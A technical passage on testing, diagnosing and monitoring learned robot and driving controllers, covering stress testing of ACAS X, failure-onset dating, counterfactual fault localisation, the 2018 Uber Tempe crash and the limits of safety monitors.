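Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only a compiled version of the software, and its internal state was hidden. The search therefore chose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same simulated flight, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

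The search builds a tree of seed sequences. At each point it either tries a new seed or picks the existing seed x with the highest value of:

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average total reward after choosing seed x at point s, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. The second term is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, so the constant c sets the balance between exploring and building on what has worked so far.

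A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random simulation on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, and it found none.

Few of the failures had a single cause. One combined turns, an instruction and a delay that were each manageable on their own. Two aircraft were turning towards each other when the system told one pilot to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond, and in that time the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began to climb towards the other aircraft from below.

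Simulating encounters between three aircraft revealed a failure that could not occur with only two. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft got contradictory messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

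Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They gave both systems the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding paths on which only ACAS X failed. From 2,700 encounters, they found 28 such paths, in 10 of the encounters. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, in 22 encounters. This comparison gives engineers specific cases in which a new system does worse than the old one, even if it is safer overall. In some of these cases, ACAS X warned the pilots later than TCAS did, because it delays warnings to reduce unnecessary alerts.

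The results depend on how the simulator models pilots. The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and never received the early traffic alerts that real pilots get. Lee and colleagues say that some of the sudden manoeuvres in the failures they found are even rarer in reality than in their model.

Koren and colleagues set up a similar search for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car starts 35 m away at 11.2 m/s, and a pedestrian 2 m from the start of the crossing walks at 1 m/s. The search controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. A run without a collision loses 100,000 points, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so the search first learns to bring them together. Smaller penalties for unusual movements and noise then favour plausible collisions. Koren and colleagues give no results for this case, and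 they warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall.

The same approach can work for other robots. For an industrial arm, the search could control a simulated worker who reaches, leans or steps into the arm's path. For a drone, it could choose the wind or the turns in the route. In each case the engineer needs a realistic model of what is likely, and people's movements near a robot are harder to model than radar noise.

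### Which steps decide the outcome

Critical-state methods look for the steps at which the robot's choice of action matters most. Besides comparing expected rewards, as described earlier, a tester can replace some of the policy's actions with random ones and see whether the result changes. A second network can be trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to the original. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones.

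Which steps the method finds critical depends on the replacement action. Suppose the braking robot has a working detector and gets a reward of 1 for any safe stop. If the tester replaces every action with a random choice between braking and driving on, the robot will almost certainly brake within the first second and stop safely, so the method would find no critical steps. If the replacement is always to drive on, replacing all three actions between 2.0 s and 2.2 s makes the robot hit the box. But replacing any one of them does no harm, because the robot can brake at the next step, so a tester who checked the steps one at a time would also find no critical steps.

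A short disturbance can therefore do as much damage as a constant one if it comes at the right time. If the detector misses every image from 0.0 s to 1.9 s, the robot still stops in time. But if it misses only the seven images from 2.0 s to 2.6 s, the robot hits the box at its full 2 m/s, just as it would if the detector missed every image. Researchers have found that, in networks trained to play video games, disturbing a small, well-chosen share of the steps lowered the score about as much as disturbing every step.

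Whether a robot has a few especially dangerous instants depends on the feedback factor g from the cup and jar example. Suppose something pushes the hand 5 mm towards the jar, 20 actions before the cup passes it with 1 cm to spare. If g is 1, the hand is still 5 mm off course when it reaches the jar. If g is 0.9, only 0.6 mm of the deviation remains, so only a push just before the jar would matter. If g is 1.05, the deviation grows to 13 mm and the cup hits the jar, so early pushes are the most dangerous. A test that adds the same small noise at every step can miss these differences, so a search should also vary the timing of a disturbance.

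### Mapping where an arm begins to fail

An engineer may want to know the whole range of conditions in which a robot fails, not just one failing run. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) mapped this range for simulated arms that pick up an object and put it down. A script, rather than a learned policy, controlled the arms. The study varied eight quantities, including the object's mass, size and friction, the number of obstacles and the error in the joint positions.

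The program first did 10,000 runs on each of two arms, spread evenly over all the conditions. The Franka Panda, which has a two-fingered gripper, succeeded in 33.3% of its runs, and the UR5e, which has a suction gripper and was tested with only five varying quantities, succeeded in 74.3%. The program then looked for values of each quantity at which the Franka succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, and did another 10,000 runs there. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor.

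Kim used the Franka results to fit a formula for the risk of failure. With the evenly spread runs, the formula gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success 75.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With both sets of runs, this rose to 78.0%. The gain is small and may come only from having more data. Kim gives the same 75.4% for 10,000 evenly spread runs and for 20,000, so it isn't clear that the two strategies had equal numbers of runs.

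Kim also gives an equation for the friction μ* at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The equation gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the figure in Kim's text for 1 kg is 0.62. An engineer should check the equation against the data before using it to limit what the arm may lift.

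The boundary also separates success at the task from failure, and not every failure is harmful. With slippery objects, the most common failure was running out of time. At the highest friction, where the arm succeeded most often, 43% of its failures were collisions. To find dangerous conditions, a program would have to search for those in which collisions become common.

Kim then tested seven VLAs on a fixed set of 68 scenarios, and none completed any. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on a group of LIBERO tasks missed the object every time. SmolVLA collided with something in 66 scenarios. A scripted controller completed all 68, which Kim takes as evidence that the test system worked. But the script probably doesn't use the camera images or the software that turns a VLA's outputs into joint movements, so its success doesn't rule out a fault in either. If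 a policy fails in every scenario, there is also no boundary between success and failure to map.

The scripted controller's success rate depended heavily on which conditions were tested. With it, the Franka succeeded in all 68 chosen scenarios but in only a third of the 10,000 evenly spread runs. Neither figure measures how often it would fail in a particular factory, where most objects might be light and easy to grip. Kim, who works for the company behind ROBOGATE, has not yet compared the map with a real arm but plans to do so in 500 runs.

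### When a search finds nothing

A failing run is useful even if nobody knows how likely it is. An engineer can replay it, look for the moment the failure began, and run it again after a repair. The run proves that the simulated robot can fail, but the engineer still has to find out whether the real one would too.

A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. When adaptive stress testing found no near miss in 82 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had missed something. Random simulation of the same kind of encounter would have made all 100 look safe. No method is reliably better than the others, as the language model's mixed results show.

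An engineer can conclude that the robot is safe from a search that finds no failures only with an argument that covers the conditions between the tested ones. This is easy for the braking robot's speed. Up to 2 m/s, a change of 0.1 m/s can't change the score by more than 0.13. If the engineer tests a speed every 0.2 m/s, every speed is within 0.1 m/s of a tested one. The lowest score in these tests is 0.2, at 2 m/s, so the robot meets the requirement at every speed in the range.

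The number of tests grows quickly with the number of quantities. Testing ten values for each of eight quantities would take 100 million runs. The 10,000 evenly spread runs on the Franka are equivalent to a grid with only about three values per quantity.

The argument also requires a known limit on how fast the score can change. There may be no useful limit once the robot touches something, because contact can change the outcome abruptly. Learned policies can also respond abruptly to small changes in an image. In those cases, a dangerous run can lie between two safe ones no matter how closely the engineer spaces the tests.

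## Finding when and where a failure began

A failing run can last a minute or more and contain thousands of messages between the robot's parts. The engineer has to work out when the failure began and which part was at fault before she can repair anything, whether a search program found the run or a real robot produced it.

### Dating a failure from its recording

According to Dong and colleagues, earlier research on robot arms mostly examined whether a run had failed and what went wrong, and largely overlooked when the failure began. They made FailTime, a collection of labelled recordings, to test how well software can find the failure onset, the earliest deviation from which a run never recovers. The short part has 1,539 runs on real arms, averaging 12 seconds, of which 579 succeeded. The long part has 100 runs, of which 57 failed, averaging 54 seconds and lasting up to two minutes.

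Six people with a background in robotics or machine learning spent more than 120 hours labeling the failures. They watched the videos alongside the arm's sensor readings and could look at examples of successful runs. They sorted the failures into ten types, such as handling the wrong object or opening the gripper wrongly. Each type had its own rule for the onset, which was the earliest action that committed the robot to that failure. The annotators' onset times differed by 50 milliseconds on average, and 99.6% of the differences were within half a second.

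The annotators agreed so closely partly because they had explicit rules and knew how each run ended. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that every failure has a sharp beginning. If a cup drifts towards a jar by a tenth of a millimetre per action, annotators who share a rule about how far is too far will agree on when the failure began, but a different rule would give a different time. The labels also leave out near misses, because a run that ends well has no onset.

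ProTracer, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, relies on a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The main difficulty is choosing the images. One image a second can miss the instant when the fingers open, while a dense video gives the model more than it can use. ProTracer therefore chooses images with the help of the arm's own sensors. For each arm it keeps two simple signals: whether the gripper is opening, closing or still, and whether the hand is moving. It then divides the run into segments in which these signals change as little as possible. The cost of a segment is:

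C = Σ over signals of (time steps at which the signal differs from its most common value in the segment)

Suppose the gripper is still for 10 steps and then opens for 5. Treating all 15 steps as one segment gives a penalty of 5, and splitting them where the gripper starts to open reduces the penalty to zero. ProTracer starts with many boundaries and repeatedly removes the one whose removal raises the penalty least, until at most 8 segments remain in a short run or 39 in a long one.

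The model receives images from these boundaries and sentences describing the movements between them. A program writes the sentences from the sensor data by fixed rules. The model then gives a verdict, a type of failure, an explanation and a time of onset. In a second version, the prompt also contains lessons that the model wrote after comparing its answers with the labels on 50 other runs. Dong and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took 40 to 60 seconds and cost about nine cents per run. The table shows the share of failures for which each method placed the onset within half a second of the label.

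| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | 27.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video and raw sensor data | 48.0% | 24.6% |
| ViFailback-8B | 46.1% | 5.3% |
| ProTracer | 71.2% | 40.4% |
| ProTracer with lessons | 77.3% | 45.6% |

Finding when a failure began is much harder than recognising one, which every method did correctly in more than 95% of short runs. ProTracer also needs both sensor data and images. Without the sensor data, it located only 31% of the onsets in short runs to within half a second. Without the images, it located 24% and named the right type of failure in only 15%.

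For long runs, 40.4% is 23 of 57 failures, and the lessons added only three more. ProTracer's average error on these runs was 4.1 seconds, even without counting the failures it didn't recognise. An engineer who replays a minute-long run from the time ProTracer gives may therefore start well after the mistake.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViFailback-8B, a vision-language model trained on questions about 5,202 runs that the team recorded on a two-armed robot. In a multiple-choice test, the model picked the image that signals the coming failure 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the best general model. It was much worse at giving an exact time, even on short FailTime runs, which come from the same collection.

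Human operators steered the robot in 4,995 of the 5,202 recordings, and the VLA π0.5 produced the other 207, so at most 207 of FailTime's 1,539 short runs can show a learned policy at work. An operator letting go of an object too early shows clearly in the sensor data, but a policy drifting slowly off course may not, so its failures could be harder to date than the table suggests.

### Why an alarm does not mark the onset

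Many robots have software that monitors a run and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The first alarm might serve as an estimate of the onset. Dong and colleagues tested this with four detectors on the short runs. Three had learned only from successful runs. Of these, RND-OE and FIDeL react to images that are unusual compared with those runs, and the third, based on the model RynnValue-8B, reacts to a drop in its estimate of how well the task is going. The fourth, a small recurrent network, had learned from FailTime's own onset labels, which gave it an advantage.

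| Detector | Alarm in failing runs | Alarm in successful runs | First alarm within 0.5 s of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | 44.8% | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| FIDeL | 34.7% | 4.1% | 0.25% |
| RynnValue-8B | 38.2% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on onset labels | 71.4% | 34.7% | 19.0% |

Missing alarms explain part of the poor results, because a failing run without an alarm counts as a miss. Even with perfect timing, FIDeL could have identified the start of at most about a third of the failures. The alarms were also poorly timed. The two detectors that react to unusual images tended to raise them too early, and RynnValue-8B tended to raise them too late.

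Subtracting two seconds would fix a detector that was always two seconds late. Dong and colleagues tried the most favourable version of this correction, shifting each detector's alarms by its median error, calculated from the test runs themselves. The three detectors without onset labels still placed fewer than 9% of onsets within half a second, and the trained network placed 18.7%, slightly fewer than before.

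A shift moves the centre of the errors but doesn't reduce their scatter. Suppose that after the best shift, a detector's alarms fall anywhere from 3.5 seconds before the onset to 3.5 seconds after it, with equal probability. Then only one alarm in seven is within half a second of the onset. If the detector also raises an alarm in only 38% of failing runs, it dates about 5% of the failures correctly. The errors in the actual tests had a similar scatter, three to four seconds around the median.

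Better detectors might reduce the scatter but could not remove its main source, because nobody can tell during the run whether a missed grasp will lead to a failure or to a successful second try. A sensitive detector reacts to slips that the arm later corrects, while a cautious one waits until the damage is visible. ProTracer has the complete recording, so it can use what happened afterwards. It also had the sensor data, whereas Dong and colleagues ran the detectors on images alone. The comparison therefore shows that first alarms are poor estimates of when a failure began, but the detectors may still be useful for stopping a robot.

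### Testing a moment by repairing from it

To test whether a failure began at a proposed moment, an engineer can also restore the simulator to that moment, make a correction and let the policy continue. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) builds this test into a training method for simulated arms.

A vision-language model first examines about one image a second, plus extra images where the arm starts, stops or changes direction. It describes a failure that the policy never resolved, then examines the time around that failure more closely, using up to about 96 images. It proposes at most three moments for a correction and must cite evidence for each from that moment or earlier. If the evidence is too weak, it proposes none.

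A second model then acts as a teacher and moves the arm. If the gripper has closed without catching the object, for example, the teacher can open it, back away, realign it and grasp the object. The original policy then takes over with its parameters unchanged. If the policy makes no progress, the system returns to where the teacher stopped, and the teacher demonstrates more of the task. The successful corrections become training data for the next version of the policy.

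After training with these corrections, the VLA π0 succeeded in 88 of 100 simulated scenes, compared with 78 after the same amount of further training on the old data. A simpler policy on another task improved from 102 to 112 successes in 130 attempts, with only 26 recorded corrections. These results are preliminary, and if the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten successes in 100 attempts about 6% of the time. The results measure whether the corrections make good training data, but not whether the system found when the failure actually began.

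The repair test can identify several moments in one failure, while an annotator has to choose one onset. For the arm whose full cup tipped over in the sixth second, a centred grasp in the third second might have saved the cup, and so might a slower turn of the wrist in the fifth. Both moments would then pass the repair test. The test is more useful to an engineer deciding what to change, because a successful repair provides a correction that works. A failed repair is harder to interpret, since a more skilful teacher might have succeeded from the same state.

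Although a real arm's motion can't be rewound, it can be corrected during the run. Zeng and colleagues had ViFailback-8B monitor π0.5 and draw corrections, such as arrows, on the camera image. When a separate controller carried out these corrections, π0.5 succeeded in 47 of 63 attempts on three tasks, compared with 32 of 63 without help. The improvement can't all be attributed to the diagnosis, because the controller also used other software to find good grasps.

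### Replacing one part and running the crash again

To find the faulty part, an engineer can replay the run in a simulator, replacing one part's output with the correct one, and check whether the crash disappears. This is a *counterfactual test*, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if that part had worked correctly.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated the test for modular driving software. They replace the outputs of the perception, prediction and localisation (estimating the car's own position) modules with correct ones from the simulator, which holds every object's true position and future path. In place of the control module, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path.

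There is no perfect planner to substitute, so the program tests the planning module indirectly. It first replaces all the other modules together with perfect versions. If the car still crashes, the program attributes the crash to the planner. Otherwise, it replaces the other modules one at a time.

The program then looks for the output that mattered. It replaces the faulty module's outputs from output i to the end of the run, and searches for the i with these two results:

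- correct outputs from i onwards: no crash
- correct outputs from i + 1 onwards: crash

A module that produces ten outputs a second produces 600 to 1,200 in a test of one or two minutes. The program halves the range of outputs it is searching after each replay, so it needs only about ten or eleven replays. No two replays are exactly alike, so the program matches outputs by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead of by their place in the sequence.

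In the example of the braking robot that never finds the box again, correct detections would still prevent the crash if they began at 2.2 s, but not at 2.3 s. The program would therefore report the detection at 2.2 s, the point of no return, although the failure began at 1.0 s. Wan and colleagues chose the last useful output because a detector often misses distant objects and finds them later without any harm. For the planner, they report the first planned path that breaks a rule, because no planner can prevent a crash once the car is too close to stop.

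They tested the program on real bugs from open-source driving software and on *injected faults*, defects that researchers deliberately put into a working module. They report that the program identified the right module every time and the right output in more than 98% of cases, within 20 minutes.

These figures assume that each crash has one faulty module, but two small errors can together cause a crash. The braking robot, for example, hits the box when its detector overestimates the distance by 0.3 m and its images also arrive 0.1 s late, but not when only one of these errors occurs. Replacing either part prevents the crash, so the test identifies both as causes. When replacing any one of several modules would prevent the crash, the program by Wan and colleagues reports only the first one it tries.

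If the errors are larger, the test can't identify either one as the cause. Suppose the detector overestimates the distance by 0.5 m and the images arrive 0.25 s late, which adds another 0.5 m of travel. The robot has only 0.4 m to spare, so it hits the box even if the engineer corrects one of the errors. She has to correct both in the same replay, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts.

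A perfect substitute can also make the test unfair. If a pedestrian suddenly turns back into the road, the turn is already in the simulator's script. A prediction module with access to the script avoids the collision, so the engineer blames the real module for missing a turn that no module could have predicted. The engineer may also blame a detector for missing a child behind a parked van. Substituting the output of the best available detector would be fairer, but the result would then depend on which detector the engineer picks.

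### Changing the surroundings first

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the scene instead of using perfect substitutes. In one case, LAV, a driving program that won a competition in the CARLA simulator, stopped suddenly in the middle of a roundabout. When the search removed a red truck ahead of the car and replayed the run, the car drove on. The truck was therefore the trigger, and the replay gave a similar run that ended well.

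ROCAS compares the messages between modules in the two runs. It scores each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Small differences always occur, so it looks for when the score for each module's messages suddenly rises. It works backwards from the sudden change in the steering and braking commands and picks the module that changed first.

Finally, it searches for a setting in that module that would have prevented the accident. LAV brakes when a network estimates a probability above 0.1 that braking is necessary. The red truck looked enough like a red light to raise that probability to about 0.2. The car drove through when the threshold was higher, but a higher speed limit made no difference. A new setting is accepted only if the car reaches the scene in much the same way as before, because otherwise the search could prevent any accident by keeping the car parked.

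Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents that earlier studies had found in LAV and in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Nobody had injected faults to cause the accidents, and the earlier studies had confirmed their causes. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten of the 12 types of accident. No setting could help in the other two types, which included seven accidents, because either other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or from behind, or the car had no drivable route to its destination. Picking the module first was essential, because a search through all 1,114 of Apollo's settings found nothing in 12 hours.

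A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. ROCAS raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 to stop LAV from braking for a traffic light on another road. The car might then drive through a real red light if the network gives it a probability of 0.6. Feng and colleagues checked the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the car completed more of them than with the old settings. But those runs resemble the ones in which braking was a mistake, so they are unlikely to reveal whether the car would miss a real red light. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting matters.

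### Diagnosis without a replay

Replays take time and need a simulator that can reproduce the accident. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces HINT, which works from a recording of the failed run, the software's documentation and its source code. HINT first finds the interval in which the car broke a rule written in signal temporal logic. It then turns the recording into an overhead picture of the scene and a written description. Language models suggest which module might be at fault and check each suggestion against the recording. For example, they check whether a module's output makes sense given its input, which distinguishes an error that began in that module from one it passed on.

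HINT then looks for the faulty code within that module. One language model infers what each step should do from the documentation alone, and another infers what it actually does from the code alone. HINT ranks the steps by how much the two accounts differ and how good the evidence is for each account.

The benchmark contains 63 injected faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's public history. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, but only three without the description of the scene. Starting from the recording alone, it listed the faulty class, a unit of program code, among its top five candidates for 42 of the 63 injected faults and seven of the nine real bugs. Claude Code, a general programming agent, listed the faulty class in its top five for five of the nine. With only nine real bugs, each one changes the result by 11 percentage points.

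Injected faults make answers easy to score, but they also simplify the problem. Zheng and colleagues kept a case only if the unchanged software passed the test and the faulty version failed it, so the inserted code is known to be the correct answer. They also assume that one module is mainly responsible for each failure. In their cases, the failure follows the fault within five seconds, and none of the faults is in perception. In a real accident, several parts may have worked poorly, and there may be no earlier version that would have driven safely.

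### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's driving software was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat.

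Wan and colleagues retell the sequence from the board's report. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle. It kept reclassifying her, which erased the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would keep walking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was in the car's lane, and the software classified her as an unknown stationary object. It planned a path around her position, but she was moving into that path. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised a bicycle moving into the car's way. By then, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it was too late to avoid a collision by braking safely.

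Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), citing the board's preliminary report, reports that the car was travelling at 43 mph when it detected Herzberg and at 39 mph when it hit her. Uber did not allow emergency braking while the software was driving. TechRadar's *Here's what the initial report into the fatal Uber self-driving car crash* adds that Uber did this to avoid erratic driving and relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not alert her. WNYC reports that the police concluded the operator had been watching a television programme.

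Several changes might have saved Herzberg's life:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The software recognises her as a pedestrian from the start | It can predict that she will cross, with about five seconds to slow down |
| It keeps the record of her movement when the label changes | It can predict her path even with the wrong label |
| Its design allows for people who cross away from a crossing | It expects someone in that place to walk into the road |
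| Uber allows emergency braking | The car hits her much more slowly, or not at all |
| The system alerts the operator early, or she is watching the road | She can brake or steer |

A rough calculation shows how much each could have done. At 43 mph the car covers 19.2 metres a second. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 26 m to stop, so it had to start braking fully at least 1.4 seconds before it would have reached her. The software had detected her about four seconds before that. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was 23 m away and could no longer stop, but immediate full braking would have slowed it to about 15 mph by the time it hit her, making her more likely to survive.

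A counterfactual test would therefore find several causes. An engineer who replaced the perception module would blame perception, and one who repaired the record of movement would blame prediction. Both would be right, because the test shows only that a given change would have prevented the crash, and other changes might have prevented it too. HINT's assumption that one module is dominant fits such a crash badly.

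Which repair to choose depends on what else each change would do. Keeping the record of movement would help with every object whose label changes, not only pedestrians. Emergency braking would help whenever the software recognises a danger late, but the car might also brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. To compare those benefits and risks, Uber's engineers would have had to test the whole car in many other situations.

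### When one network does everything

An end-to-end policy has no detection or prediction to replace. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS can still find the object that triggered an accident under such a policy, but can't identify a module or a setting. Zheng and colleagues developed HINT for modular software only. ProTracer can still find when the failure began, because it needs only the video and the arm's sensor data, not access to the policy.

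An engineer can still experiment with the network's inputs and outputs. If a robot arm knocks over a glass, she can restore the scene in a simulator, remove a second glass or brighten the light, and run the policy again. She can also replace one action, or a whole chunk, with a better one. She can test the parts around the network in the same way. For the tipped cup, whose grasp relied on an image half a second old, she could give the network a current image, or have the simulator move the hand exactly as the network requested. If the cup then stays upright, the delay or the controller contributed to the failure. But if the cup tips over only when the network chooses the actions, she knows only that the fault is somewhere in a very large set of parameters.

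Joint training complicates the test even when a policy has recognisable blocks. An engineer can replace the forecast with the true future movements and replay the failure. But the planning block learned from forecasts with particular errors, and may do worse with correct ones. So if the replay still ends in a crash, she can't conclude that the forecast didn't contribute to the original crash.

Many end-to-end policies also sample their actions at random, so she has to run each replay several times before she can attribute a good result to the change.

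Once an engineer has found when the failure began and what triggered it, she usually has to repair an end-to-end policy through its training data, for example by adding corrections like those Zhang's teacher recorded. In a modular system, she might replace the detector and leave the planner's code alone. Retraining a single network can change its actions in every situation, including those it used to handle safely, so runs that the old version passed are no longer evidence about the new one.

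## Whether monitors and separate proofs can replace tests of the whole robot

Many engineers try to avoid retesting the whole robot after every policy update by adding a *safety monitor*, a separate subsystem that detects hazards and overrides the learned controller. They treat the controller as untrustworthy and put their effort into a monitor simple enough to check thoroughly.

The case for this arrangement rests on a multiplication. Let a hazard be a situation that will end in an accident unless the monitor intervenes, and let the monitor's *coverage* be the share of these hazards that it turns into safe outcomes. Then:

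accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

Suppose the controller creates 0.001 hazards an hour and the monitor's coverage is 99%. The accident rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 an hour, or one accident in 100,000 hours. Engineers would have to run the robot for about a million hours to see ten accidents, but only about 10,000 hours to see ten hazards. They could measure the coverage by staging a few thousand hazards in a simulator. After an update, they would only have to measure the hazard rate again.

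### Why coverage depends on the controller

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory. A monitor's coverage is an average over the hazards one particular controller creates, so a new controller can change it even if the monitor stays the same.

For example, suppose a monitor stops all easy hazards, such as a slow approach to a parked car, and half of the hard ones, such as a cyclist who appears from behind a van. The engineers then retrain the controller:

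| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per hour | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Share of hazards that are hard | 2% | 40% |
| Coverage | 99% | 80% |
| Accidents per hour | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

The new controller creates a tenth as many hazards, but the robot has twice as many accidents. An engineer who combined the new hazard rate with the old coverage would predict 0.000001 accidents an hour, a twentieth of the actual rate.

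Accidents doubled because the hard hazards became twice as frequent, rising from 0.00002 to 0.00004 an hour. If they had stayed at 0.00002 while the easy ones became rarer, coverage would still have fallen, but the accident rate would not have changed. This suggests a more careful version of the formula, with a separate term for each kind of hazard:

accident rate = Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the hourly rate of hazards of kind i, and cᵢ is the monitor's coverage for that kind. The engineers can keep the old values of cᵢ only if each kind of hazard is as difficult as before. If the new controller approaches parked cars faster, for instance, the monitor may no longer stop every approach. The more careful formula also removes most of the savings in testing time. The old controller created a hard hazard only once in 50,000 hours, so measuring that rate takes half as long as counting accidents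 directly.

### Five versions of a simulated driver

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained an end-to-end network by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was conventional software with its own laser scanner. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the object was too near for the car's speed.

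The test used 150 trips through a simulated town, each run at four levels of traffic and with four sets of random events, for 2,400 scenarios in total. Each version of the network first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. A needless stop earlier in the trip could have changed the traffic, and the same hazard might never have occurred.

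The second and fifth versions make the clearest comparison. The table gives the second version's figure first, then the fifth's.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
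| Twice as many of both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor, but more often with it. Averaged over the four levels, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage hadn't changed since the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

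The monitored car was sometimes safer after more training. In normal traffic, its first version crashed 0.228 times per kilometre, far more often than its fifth. The monitor reduced crashes for every version. Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, and the 4% difference in normal traffic could easily be due to chance. The fall in coverage is much larger and occurs at all four levels.

These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs in a mature product. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that it can happen. They conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part.

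The experiment also leaves out harm that a monitor can cause. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. On a real road, each could make the car brake hard in front of other traffic. The controller might also learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely if the monitor didn't interrupt them halfway. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. It plausibly could, because the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor catches, and those left would mostly be ones the monitor misses.

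### Protection that works for any controller

The objection doesn't apply to protection that works no matter what the controller does. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. If the cage is strong enough, the robots can't reach anyone outside it whatever policy they run, so the cage doesn't have to be tested again for each new policy. A limit on motor torque works in much the same way.

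A monitor can have this property too. For the braking robot, a monitor that commands full braking at the stopping distance of 1.6 m prevents the collision whatever the controller did before. This assumes that the monitor measures distance and speed correctly, that the box stands still, and that the brakes work as specified.

The controller can affect whether these assumptions hold. If a new policy takes corners more tightly, a box may not come into view until it is 1 m away. If the policy takes a shortcut across a wet floor, the brakes may be too weak. An engineer can prove once that the monitor works under its assumptions, but has to find out how often those assumptions fail with the controller the robot will use.

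### A small network that makes the final choice

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) build this kind of protection into the policy itself. Their architecture, FEARL, divides the policy into two networks. A large network condenses the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from this list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner.

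The safety rules concern only the sensor readings and the action. One rule might forbid the robot from driving forward if something is too close in front. A verification program checks the small network against such rules for every possible list of numbers from the large one, including lists that result from the large network's errors or hallucinations.

The program doesn't succeed for all inputs. It marks the regions where it can certify the small network, and a *shield* watches the rest while the robot is running, replacing any unsafe action with a safe one. In simulation, the shield reduced the rate of rule violations to zero on every task:

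| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

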